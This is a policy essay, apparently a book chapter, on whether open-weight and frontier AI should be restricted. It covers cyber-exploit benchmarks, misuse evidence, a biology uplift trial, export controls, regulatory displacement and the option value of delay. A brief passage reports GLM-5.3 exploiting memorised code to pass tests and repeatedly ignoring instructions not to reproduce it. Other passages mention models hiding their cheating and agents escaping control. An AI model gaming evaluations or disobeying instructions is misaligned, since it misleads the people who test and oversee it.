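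The researchers also tested the models on 100 tasks drawn at random from an internal Anthropic benchmark. GLM-5.3 took complete control of the target program in 4% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6%, while the older GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. In a third test, with less than an hour of an expert's attention over a day, GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a popular browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maker. The researchers also judged GLM-5.3's safeguards to be weak.

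Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it matters that others reached similar conclusions. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had published an assessment twelve days earlier. Blanco reports that CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity so far and placed it about four months behind the American frontier.

GLM-5.3 matches a model from April, and the best closed models have improved since then. By Z.ai's own figures, reported in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 78.0% for Anthropic's later Mythos 5. On a test of finding flaws rather than exploiting them, GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher, with 84.5% against 83.8%.

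ExploitBench also gives credit for partial progress, so its percentages are much higher than Anthropic's 12% and 14%. The Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32% in July without completing any full exploits, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The best closed models completed about 20 of the 41. Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June, so open-weight models apparently went from no complete exploits on this benchmark to dozens within about six weeks.

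Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, used longer tasks based on real incidents. GLM-5.3 had to choose a way into a simulated network, carry out steps that depended on each other, and recover from failures. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of the 13 scenarios and completed three of them at least once. This was the strongest result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, though "at least once" does not show how often it failed at those three.

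Irregular also found a reason to doubt some tests of this kind. In a separate exercise, researchers inserted flaws into open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model had memorised in training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs they examined. A model that has memorised the original code can detect what has changed, which it could not do with private code. When the researchers told it not to reproduce memorised code, it repeatedly did so anyway. That failure to follow instructions should concern a company that gives the model access to its own network, even if it might not bother a criminal.

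### How far open-weight models lag

The gap between open and closed models determines how long restricting one model's release can delay a capability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this gap by comparing the release dates of open and closed models with similar scores. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four to seven months for the leading open-weight models of mid-2026, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

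The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks that ranged from novice to expert difficulty, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February. The higher figure comes from a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model from November 2025. AISI treats this second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The network was also easier to attack than a real one, since nobody was defending it and models were not penalized for setting off alarms.

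AISI did not test GLM-5.3, but other estimates include it. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Alexander Barry of the research group Epoch AI estimates that it is six to seven months behind closed models on Epoch's index of cyber capability, somewhat longer than CAISI's four months. The methods differ, so these figures do not show whether the gap is widening or narrowing. They all cover only cybersecurity, and the lag in biology could be quite different.

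Cost may matter as much as timing. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a long attack on the simulated network would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. The same attack would cost roughly $85 with the closed models they resembled. DeepSeek's model got less far, but a criminal who can afford only one attempt with a closed model could make about 70 with DeepSeek's. Cheaper attempts let each attacker try more often, which raises the total risk even if the number of attackers stays the same.

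### Whether serious attacks followed

Once a model is released, researchers can check what people do with it as well as what it can do in laboratory tests. On 6 October 2026, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, Nathan Lambert wrote that there was little public evidence that much had changed. He also argued that if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos Preview in April, the world would have been more or less fine. He expected more security incidents, but as an acceleration of an existing trend rather than a sudden jump in danger.

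Later that month, researchers disclosed a wave of critical flaws in widely used software, which people began to call Black October. The flaws included PHP2Shell, which affected the programming language PHP, and others in GitLab, a service where programmers store and share code. Lambert (2026) revisited his claim on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He largely stood by it, but wrote that he was "nervous" and that "fine" might not be the right word for an expensive change in how the whole industry works with software. He also gave more credit to those who had warned of a new era of instability without predicting disaster.

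A wave of disclosures is weak evidence about open weights, since it does not show which models people used to find the flaws or whether criminals exploited them. Lambert says developers were already building fixes, although the Wall Street Journal had reported that the people who respond to cyberattacks were strained. He also mentions a rise in reported hacks and the suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance at the end of October, but notes that the cryptocurrency industry already had a long history of thefts.

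He argues more convincingly that an attack requires more than a way to exploit a flaw. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to create a web page that could steal files from anyone who visited it in Firefox. To profit from that, a criminal would still have to get victims to visit the page, avoid detection, and find files worth stealing, all before Firefox's developers fixed the flaw. Laboratory tests usually measure only one or two of these steps.

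Lambert also argued that, based on public information, closed models were responsible for most existing AI attacks, not open ones. But companies monitor their closed models and publish reports about misuse, while nobody keeps such a record for an open model running on a criminal's own computer. Even if open models caused just as many attacks, fewer would appear in the public record.

Suppose the chance each month of a serious attack that investigators publicly trace to GLM-5.3 is 20% if the system is very dangerous and 2% if it is not. Someone who initially put the probability that it is very dangerous at 50% should lower it to 40% after two months without such an attack, and to below 1% after two years. Lambert's evidence therefore counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but not yet against a slower rise in harm.

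### A trial with biology novices

Biological weapons would fit the objection better than hacking does, because a virus can spread far beyond its first victims and nobody can install a fix overnight. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, provides the best experimental evidence on whether AI helps people with the necessary laboratory work. In a real laboratory in the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a set of tasks that together resembled part of the work of producing a virus. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the others could use only the internet.

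The AI models made no significant difference. About 5% of the people with AI (roughly four people) completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those without it (roughly five). This is reassuring about the novices and models in the trial. It also shows why written tests can be misleading, since a model may answer questions about a procedure well while its user still fails to carry it out.

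But with so few successes, the trial could have missed a large effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate from about 7% to 13%, a trial of this size would have found a significant difference only just over a quarter of the time. People with AI succeeded more often at four of the five individual tasks, including cell culture, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of those without AI. None of these differences was significant, but they are compatible with a moderate benefit.

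The trial provides little evidence about today's models, which are more than a year newer. It also did not include trained biologists, who might need help with only one difficult step. Nobody could ethically test the people who matter most, those who want to cause an epidemic and would keep trying for years. In their case, the objection rests less on measured effects than on how much harm they would do if they succeeded.

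In its July assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI found that the model blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models tested for comparison. CAISI added that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however strong.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

A developer could avoid this problem by never teaching the model the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which automatic filters had removed text related to biological threats. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. The models trained on filtered data knew much less about such threats but did about as well as the others on unrelated tasks.

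The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the filtered models on 300 million tokens of relevant text. These models resisted this far better than models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so a model connected to a search engine or a folder of scientific papers might regain much of what the filter removed. The experiment used small models, and larger ones may be able to work out the missing facts from the science left in their training data. An attacker with better data could also retrain a filtered model for longer.

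Filtering is even less promising for hacking. Finding a flaw to repair it takes nearly the same knowledge as finding one to exploit it, and much of that knowledge is ordinary programming. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, so it could have left that training out. But according to eWeek, the company also said the model's security skills emerged late in training. If models that are good at programming become good at hacking without anyone intending it, a filter that prevented this would also make them much worse at programming.

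In *How to Regulate Unsecured "Open-Source" AI* (Harris, 2023), David Evan Harris, a former Meta employee, proposed pausing new releases of open-weight models until removing their safety features took about as much effort as training a similar model from scratch. This standard is a sensible use of marginal risk, because an attacker who has to do that much work gains almost nothing from the download. But it would become easier to meet each year as training became cheaper, even if the models became no safer.

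Harris also suggested treating a model as higher-risk if it cost more than $100,000 to train. That threshold would have covered Falcon, an open model that Kapoor and Narayanan used as an example in 2023, although nobody has shown that Falcon could cause mass harm. A rule based on tests for specific abilities would not restrict such models.

Governments could also pay for safer open models. Hedlin proposes that the US government promise to pay American developers who produce open-weight models that meet set standards of performance and safety. Developers would be paid only once they delivered, and he thinks the total would need to be tens of billions of dollars. The plan forbids nothing, so even a strict supporter of an open design space could accept it, but it would not stop another developer from publishing a model with no safeguards.

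### Which restriction the evidence supports

The evidence on hacking is mainly about the danger of publishing a model's weights. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 were nearly equal at building exploits. Anthropic could choose who used its model, monitor what they did and cut them off, but Z.ai gave up those powers when it published the weights. If GLM-5.3 is too dangerous to let anyone download, that is a reason to restrict its publication rather than to ban training such a model, especially since defenders can use one too. Even the case for restricting publication is still uncertain, because the predicted disaster had not happened by the end of October.

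Laws on use already forbid hacking and biological weapons almost everywhere. They deter many people, but the objection is about those they do not deter, including criminals in countries that will not extradite them. A use restriction also does nothing about an AI agent that breaks into another company's systems while its developer is testing it.

In biology, the measured effect is small and uncertain, but the possible harm is enormous. Requiring developers to filter training data looks like a reasonable precaution because it seems to have few drawbacks. The requirement would be a design restriction if a government applied it to every model, but a condition on release if it applied only to models whose weights a developer wanted to publish. Researchers could then still train an unfiltered model for legitimate work such as vaccine design.

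Loss of control is the only danger that clearly points towards restricting which systems may be built. Even there, the incidents of 2026 support rules on containment and on testing during development more than they support banning a class of systems. To justify a ban, a critic would have to show that careful developers could not contain those systems, or that too few developers would be careful. Aguirre believes this of superintelligence. The incidents make his fear easier to take seriously, but they involved systems much weaker than superintelligence, and people did regain control of them.

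A supporter of the strong openness thesis could therefore accept controls on release and containment and still hold that people should be free to build any system. That position depends on developers keeping control of their weights. If a thief copies the weights, or another developer trains an equivalent model and publishes it, millions of people can get the capability without the first developer's consent. In cybersecurity, an equivalent open-weight model has lately followed the original within four to seven months.

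## Whether restrictions only move development elsewhere

Many opponents of AI regulation argue that restrictions only move dangerous work elsewhere. A rule binds people only where a government enforces it, so a developer in another country may still train a model equivalent to one the rule prohibits. On this view, development moves to countries or groups that take less care, the restricting country loses influence over how others build AI, and the world ends up less safe.

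Two quantities decide whether this happens. Let *m* be the share of the restricted development that takes place elsewhere because of the restriction, and *c* how dangerous that work is compared with the same work at home. The restriction raises total harm only if

*m* × *c* > 1.

If half the work moves abroad, it has to become more than twice as dangerous there for the restriction to increase the total danger. Work that foreign companies would have done anyway doesn't count towards *m*, the share that moves. If China would have built a system whatever the United States did, an American ban may achieve little, but it didn't cause that work to move.

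### Two predictions from 2023

In *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, 1a3orn imagines a US ban that drives AI development abroad. A film in which an AI kills everyone on Earth frightens the United States into passing a harsh law. OpenAI and Anthropic close, and nobody may link more than a handful of advanced chips. Some American researchers move to India and Australia, which the US government cannot pressure because it needs their support against China. Within one to four years AI is as advanced as it was before the ban, but the leading work now happens in countries that care less about safety. American safety research from those years is nearly useless because it used only weak systems. 1a3orn doubts that exactly this would happen, but thinks something like it could if fear drove policy. The imagined ban still delays AI by up to four years, and a country might have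 used that time to improve its defences.

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made a longer case the same year in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. Belrose distinguishes the pause that advocates would design from the one that governments would adopt, which would probably cover only some Western countries. Under the latter, Belrose expects that some laboratories would carry on illegally, the least cautious researchers would take jobs with foreign laboratories, perhaps remotely, and other governments would invest more in AI to get ahead during the pause. All of this would raise *m*, and *c* would also rise because the researchers who switched would be the least cautious.

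Belrose also argues that researchers learn to make AI safe by testing their ideas on new models, and that a pause would have left them with GPT-4. Later events partly support this, because much of what researchers know about models that hide their cheating comes from systems trained after 2023. But a pause would have postponed those systems along with the research on them.

Another claim is that a pause would make later progress more abrupt. Chips would keep improving while nobody could use them for larger training runs. Belrose notes that the computing power a given sum buys doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, it would be 16 times greater after ten years and 256 times after twenty. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, developers could jump to much stronger systems without first building the intermediate ones, in which people might have found and fixed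 faults. Belrose calls this stored-up computing power a hardware overhang.

The size of the overhang depends on the length of the pause. By the same figures, chips would improve by about 32% in one year and 74% in two, which is not much of a jump. Companies could also stockpile chips and work out better methods on paper, though. A government could raise the limit gradually instead of lifting it at once, but Belrose doubts that politicians would manage that, especially if foreign rivals were catching up. A pause that pushed most development abroad would leave a smaller overhang than one that stopped it, because foreign developers would have been using the better chips all along.

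### Rules that fail and rules that do harm

In a note added to the essay, Belrose opposes a pause both because the world will probably never agree on one that works and because, if it did, the global powers needed to enforce it would create an unacceptable risk of permanent tyranny.

People often conflate these objections, but they call for different answers. Better inspection would help if governments cannot enforce a rule, but would make things worse if the danger is that they enforce it too well. The two objections also cannot both apply at full strength, because a government that cannot find secret laboratories is not yet the all-seeing tyranny that Belrose fears. Such a government could still do a great deal of damage while trying to find them.

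A rule can also do harm by constraining only people who obey the law. Amodei noted that bans on Chinese open-weight models would not stop criminals. Such a ban would, however, have deprived Hugging Face of the model it used to investigate the July attack. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative may reduce what authorities can see without reducing the risk in proportion. In that case, development or use stays in the country but becomes harder to monitor.

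### How easily a frontier developer can move

People can move more easily than data centres. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, cites a finding that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had done their undergraduate degrees in China. Many of them could presumably return to work there if American laboratories closed.

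Those researchers would also need computing power. Only a few companies can do frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, notes that frontier-scale data centres use too much power and land to hide, though regulators cannot assume that every developer will always need one. Abiri cites a 2025 estimate that the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China. A company that left to escape an American rule would have to find equivalent capacity abroad. It would probably also want American-designed chips, whose export the US government can block. *m* should therefore be lower for an American restriction than for the same restriction in a country with no control over the chip supply.

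More development would move abroad over time, because a company cannot easily move an existing data centre but can build the next one in another country. Anthropic told the US government in 2025 that developers might have to relocate overseas if they could not get enough energy. It had an interest in cheaper power and was not talking about safety rules, but a permanent ban could affect the same decisions about where to build. A short pause would give companies much less reason to build elsewhere.

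A law can also apply to a developer that leaves. The EU's AI Act covers foreign providers if they intend people in the Union to use their systems' output, according to a passage quoted in *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025). A company that moves from Paris to Dubai therefore does not escape the Act if it still wants European customers. In 2023 Sam Altman suggested that OpenAI might leave the EU if the rules were too strict, but the company still sells its models there. The Act does not cover a laboratory that wants no European customers, or a system that a company uses only for its own research abroad. Controlling access to its market therefore protects a country less from risks that arise during development than from risks posed by products.

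### What controls on chips and weights can reach

Governments that want to affect development abroad can restrict exports of chips or model weights, or foreign access to a model, and each restriction stops different people.

| Control | Whom it can stop | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on chip exports | Foreign developers who need large new data centres | Chips already abroad, and methods that need fewer chips |
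| Licence to export unpublished weights | The company that holds the weights | An equivalent model that somebody else trains |
| Licence for access to a hosted model | Anyone who uses it through the company | Users who switch to another model |
| Ban on using published weights | Law-abiding companies and cloud providers | Private copies, and users in other countries |

Chips are physical objects that few companies can make, so governments can control them better than files. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that export controls have limited the computing power of Chinese companies. But DeepSeek built highly competitive models, because developers can also improve AI through more efficient algorithms and designs.

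Chip controls may have encouraged Chinese companies to publish their weights. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that a company short of chips struggles to serve its users while training its next model. If it publishes the weights, other people can run the model on their own hardware. American policy may thus have limited how much Chinese companies could train while making their models easier to obtain.

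Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a developer has published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Hardware is a plausible one because, according to Webster, the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of it to run at full capacity. A government can regulate the data centres and cloud providers that somebody would need to run thousands of copies, but it is much harder to stop somebody who needs only one copy for one attack.

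Access to a hosted model is the easiest thing to cut off. The order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 required a licence before any foreign person, even an Anthropic employee, could have access to them, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The models' weights never had to leave the United States. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* explains that access to a capability crosses the border in such cases, and that open-weight models have so far escaped export licensing because nobody can contain them after publication. The controls therefore work best on models whose developers can already monitor users and cut them off. A foreign company that loses such a model may well replace it with one that nobody supervises.

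### American proposals to curb Chinese models

In July 2026, after the release of Kimi K3, Axios reported that US officials were again considering ways to keep American companies from using Chinese models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had looked at putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would in effect require Americans to get a licence to use their technology. Officials were also considering public security warnings and limits on government purchases.

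The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), in *中国AI放大招后，美政府被曝要下黑手* (2026), gives more of the Axios account. The White House had considered an order that would let companies use Chinese models only if they could guarantee security and accepted liability for leaked data. In summer 2025, the Commerce Department had circulated a draft rule against Chinese open-weight models, based on its supply-chain powers, but officials stopped it because they feared it would stifle innovation. One source told Axios that every three to five months, a leading laboratory or one of its allies proposes that the government ban open models.

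Uko (2026) reports in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that an outright ban on these models would be nearly impossible to enforce because people can download the weights. The milder measures would be easier to enforce because they apply to large companies that worry about contracts and lawsuits. They may be enough if the aim is to protect those companies' data.

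American restrictions would also leave the rest of the world free to use Chinese models. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares China's approach to Huawei's in telecommunications: give the weights away, sell the technology around them, and benefit from the resulting dependency. If the United States restricted open weights without offering an alternative, it could lose influence in the way 1a3orn describes. *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines whether a government could implement a ban on open-weight models and what a ban would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it relies on. A government that runs a downloaded model on its own computers does not have to worry that Washington will switch it off. After the events of June, many governments would have a good reason not to join an American ban.

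### China's debate and its draft export controls

China, which the displacement argument usually treats as the place where development goes to escape rules, also regulates AI. According to Abiri, it dropped a planned general licensing requirement from its 2023 regulation of generative AI but kept security assessments, algorithm registration and strict content controls. These rules serve political control at least as much as safety, so they don't show that Chinese developers take as much care over catastrophic risks as developers elsewhere.

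Webster thinks the Chinese government has not yet decided how to balance openness in AI against security and control. Many people took the call for "open source and openness" by China's leader, Xi Jinping, in a July 2026 speech as a firm commitment to open weights. But in the same speech Xi also called for security and controllability, and he ended by asking for better measures against loss of control. The government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, so it evidently did not consider the releases of mid-2026 an unacceptable risk. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change its mind, because the state already watches its internet closely, but he thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests might.

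On 16 October China published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they would apply when models containing restricted technology are deployed abroad, but not when they are accessed through programming interfaces. The American order of June did nearly the opposite, cutting off foreigners' access to models hosted in the United States. The Chinese draft would exempt technology already public through open-source releases and simplify licensing for new open-source exports.

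The wider draft adds 40 technologies to China's export control list, 14 of them prohibited and 26 restricted, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The prohibited AI items include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve national defence. The commerce ministry describes the revision as routine and not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The revision was still a draft on 29 October, but exporters had been required to register some transfers in advance since the day it was published, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

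The draft keeps valuable technology in China but does not forbid anyone there from building it, so it is poor evidence that China would accept limits on development. It does undermine the claim that China will always let its technology spread while other countries restrict theirs.

### Abiri's reply to the race argument

Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. This belief assumes that a short period of faster development can give a country a lasting lead, that safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and that being first adds more security than hasty development takes away.

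Abiri disputes the idea of a lasting lead, citing a public ranking on which the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. He also disputes that rules are a heavy burden, pointing to companies that say good governance streamlines their work and to environmental standards that helped to create electric car makers. He argues that when countries drop their rules out of fear of one another, all of them become less safe, because racing without safeguards spreads the means to make biological weapons and leads countries to deploy systems they cannot control.

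The evidence about leads is also a problem for Abiri, because if rivals are only months behind, a country that restricts itself alone could soon lose its position. But catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, according to a paper Abiri cites. Followers may therefore slow down when the leader stops showing them what works, in which case some of the restricted work would not happen anywhere.

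His point about costs applies best to light rules. A duty to test models may barely slow a company down and so give it little reason to leave. A pause or a ban is meant to slow development, so its defenders cannot say it has no effect on the race, and they need other countries to stop too.

### Restriction by one country and by two

An invented example shows why. Countries A and B each have an AI industry that gives its own country a benefit of 4 but causes expected harm of 3 to each country. If only one of them restricts AI, its whole industry moves to the other and becomes a third more dangerous. The host country then gets a benefit of 8, and the expected harm to each country rises from 6 to 7. Each cell in the table shows benefit minus harm.

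| | B allows development | B restricts it |
|---|---|---|
| **A allows development** | A: −2, B: −2 | A: +1, B: −7 |
| **A restricts it** | A: −7, B: +1 | A: 0, B: 0 |

A and B are each better off allowing development, whatever the other does. Both therefore allow it and end up at −2, although both would be better off if they restricted it together.

The example assumes that *m* is 1. If only a quarter of A's industry moved, a restriction by A alone would cut the harm to each country from 6 to 4. The world would be safer, but A would still fall from −2 to −4 because it would give up its benefit. A restriction could therefore hurt the United States without making the world more dangerous. The openness argument depends on showing that a restriction would increase the danger, not just that it would hurt the country imposing it.

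A promise alone does not solve the problem, since each country gains 1 by secretly breaking it. Suppose the other country discovers the breach with probability *v*, early enough to resume its own development and bring both back to −2. Cheating then yields 1 − 3*v* on average, which is negative when *v* exceeds one third. Imperfect inspection can therefore be enough, but it has to be better the greater the advantage from cheating. Belrose expects that advantage to be enormous, because AI would be more useful in war than chemical weapons, which countries have agreed to ban. But as long as frontier training needs huge data centres, inspectors would have only a few sites to watch. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes international institutions modelled on those that inspect nuclear facilities and limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

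### How US law might limit restrictions

Other countries would have little reason to trust an American promise if US courts could strike down the law that carried it out. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech, probably covers the algorithms behind AI models but not the weights. They draw on a case from the 1990s in which the author of an encryption program challenged a licensing rule that kept him from publishing it. A district court agreed that his software was speech, but by their account the appeals court did not extend this to object code, which is meant for machines rather than human readers. The Supreme Court never settled the question.

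Secrecy rules for AI research would face the strictest legal test. Courts presume that banning speech before publication is unconstitutional, so the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Mark and Scher think a licence for releasing models would probably survive if the procedure were fair. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends that any licensing system include protections for speech either way. In US law, these protections usually include a quick decision and prompt review by a judge, which would also help small developers that cannot wait long.

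Administrative law may be a bigger obstacle to licensing. Mark and Scher expect courts to require a new act of Congress before an agency can make decisions this important, and they warn that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI. The government has so far relied on older powers. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, letting a foreigner use a hosted model may not count as releasing technology under the export rules, which have treated cloud computing as a service outside their scope. By October the Trump administration also had what Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls a de facto licensing system. It was based on an unpublished framework, and outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

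A federal cap on training computation would raise fewer free-speech questions than a ban on publishing research. American law therefore most strongly protects the knowledge of how to build AI, which also crosses borders more easily than chips or data centres.

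## Trial and error when mistakes cannot be undone

Even a restriction enforced worldwide could make AI less safe if it kept people from learning what goes wrong. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that societies become safer mainly by trying things and correcting the errors. On this view, a government that requires proof of safety before allowing a trial prevents people from learning how to make things safer.

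### Wildavsky's case against "trial without error"

Wildavsky had already made the case in a letter to the magazine American Scientist, written four days after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), he attacked the rule that nobody may try anything without a guarantee against mistakes. Nobody knows for certain how a new thing will turn out, so the rule would forbid everything new, and he thought it would have ruled out the steam engine.

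The first models of a machine are rarely reliable. People find the faults by using them, and make the second generation safer. If the first generation is never built, nobody can learn from its faults. Trying to prove in advance that no harm will occur is also very expensive, because people can imagine far more harms than ever happen and have to rule out each one. That leaves society with fewer resources to deal with the harm that nobody imagined. Wildavsky expected the expense to drive out small organisations, leaving a few large ones that all respond to danger in the same way. Serious accidents might become rarer, but an unexpected one would be more likely to end in catastrophe.

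A ban can also replace a known danger with an unknown one. Contemporary Thinkers, a website on political thought, summarises his view that banning a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use may lead people to replace it with one they know much less about. The critics who feared in 2023 that a ban on language models would lead to stranger kinds of agent made a similar argument.

AEI, an American think tank that favours free markets, has applied Wildavsky's ideas to AI in an essay. It argues that safety "has to be searched for", that the search cannot be separated from progress in AI, and that parts of a system must face risks so that the whole can adapt. It concludes that open-source AI is a cornerstone of safety. That follows only if a failure stays within one part of the system. The harm from a faulty chatbot in one company stays there, but a virus that somebody designed with a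 downloaded model might spread.

Wildavsky himself accepted some precaution. He wanted to balance anticipation, which means preventing harm before it occurs, with resilience, the capacity to recover afterwards. He would have guarded against the most likely and most dangerous harms and left the rest to resilience. Because resilience depends on variety, he wrote that he would want to limit nuclear power if it were about to dominate the energy industry. A supporter of the strong openness thesis could not accept such a limit, since it restricts a technology to keep its alternatives available.

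### When people can learn from errors

Trial and error makes people safer only if they notice their errors, survive them and can correct them. A company that sells a faulty kettle usually meets all three conditions, because customers complain, few are seriously injured, and the company changes the design. But the diseases asbestos causes often appear decades after exposure, so builders had put it into millions of buildings before most people understood the danger.

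Wildavsky knew that his argument had limits. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) considered a society so fragile that the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe, and wrote that it would need to "anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover". Anyone who applies Wildavsky's argument to AI therefore has to show that people could recover from AI's errors. His general argument doesn't show this, and most people who want to restrict AI deny it for at least some systems.

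David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, pointed out a further difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change early on, when people don't yet know its harmful effects. By the time they do, "change has become expensive, difficult and time consuming", as quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012). According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, this happens because people and institutions adjust their behaviour to the technology, and groups form that benefit from it and obstruct control.

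Collingridge's dilemma is a problem for both sides. People who rely on trial and error may find an error too late to correct it easily, while regulators who act early don't yet know what a technology's effects will be. Collingridge advised choosing whatever would be easiest to correct later. Regulators can apply that advice to their own rules, because laws also gain supporters over time and become harder to correct. A compliance industry, the officials who run the system and licensed companies would all have reasons to defend an AI licensing law, even if it proved to be a mistake.

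### A two-period example

The value of trying a new system depends heavily on whether people can stop using it. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of being harmless and a 10% chance of being harmful. In each of two periods, it yields 1 unit of benefit if it is harmless and does 15 units of harm if it is harmful. Deploying it for one period without knowing which it is has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 15 = −0.6.

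| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy irrevocably | −0.6 | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| Deploy, learn, and stop if it is harmful | −0.6 | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| Wait while research reveals the truth | 0 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Never deploy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Trying a system is better than banning it forever if people can stop it when it proves harmful, and worse if they can't. Waiting is the best choice, but only if research can show whether the system is harmful without deploying it. Otherwise, people know no more in the second period than in the first, and deploying then is worth −0.6.

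Real cases lie between these extremes. Deploying a system is worse than never deploying it if the chance that people fail to stop a harmful one exceeds 20%. Waiting for research is better than deploying a system that people can reliably stop only if the research would catch more than 60% of harmful systems.

The size of the harm matters even when people can always stop. If a harmful system causes a loss of more than 18 in its first period, trying it is worse than never deploying it. The damage is done before anyone can learn from it, and after a loss as large as human extinction, nobody would be left to learn.

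### Why delay can be worth more than it costs

Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping a choice open. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed it in 1974, using as their main example the development of a natural area that could not be restored. They showed that when better information is expected, an irreversible project must meet a stricter standard than an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits, even if the person deciding is not averse to risk.

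If a harmful system in the same example causes a loss of only 5 per period, deployment is worth 0.4 per period on average, or 0.8 over two periods. Waiting for research to reveal whether the system is harmful is worth 0.9. People should therefore wait if deployment is irrevocable, even though they expect the system to do more good than harm. If they can stop the system after deploying it, they should deploy at once, because that is worth 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3.

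*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) develops a fuller model of this kind with AI in mind. Each sector of an economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. There is some chance of a disaster, meaning that the new technology turns out to have many harmful uses. Some sectors that have adopted it then can't switch back, and the damage is greater the more capable the technology has become. The paper gives the example of language models in secondary schools, whose use may be impossible to roll back even if it clearly harms learning.

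In the paper's numerical example, a disaster has a 20% chance of happening and would take 20 years to arrive on average. By Bayes' rule, the estimated chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3% after 40. If the disaster happened, half of the sectors that had adopted the new technology would be unable to go back to the old one, and the damage in each would be one to five times its output. The best plan is to start with the least dangerous sectors and add the others slowly. If output grows by 2% a year with the old technology, full adoption should take about 40 years when the new one raises growth to 2.6%, and almost 60 years when it raises growth to 3.8%.

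In the model, a technology's faster improvement can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. A technology that improves faster also does more damage if it goes wrong, and when the future gains are very large, a short delay loses relatively little of their value. This result holds only if the potential damage is large. If the damage is smaller than the benefit, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

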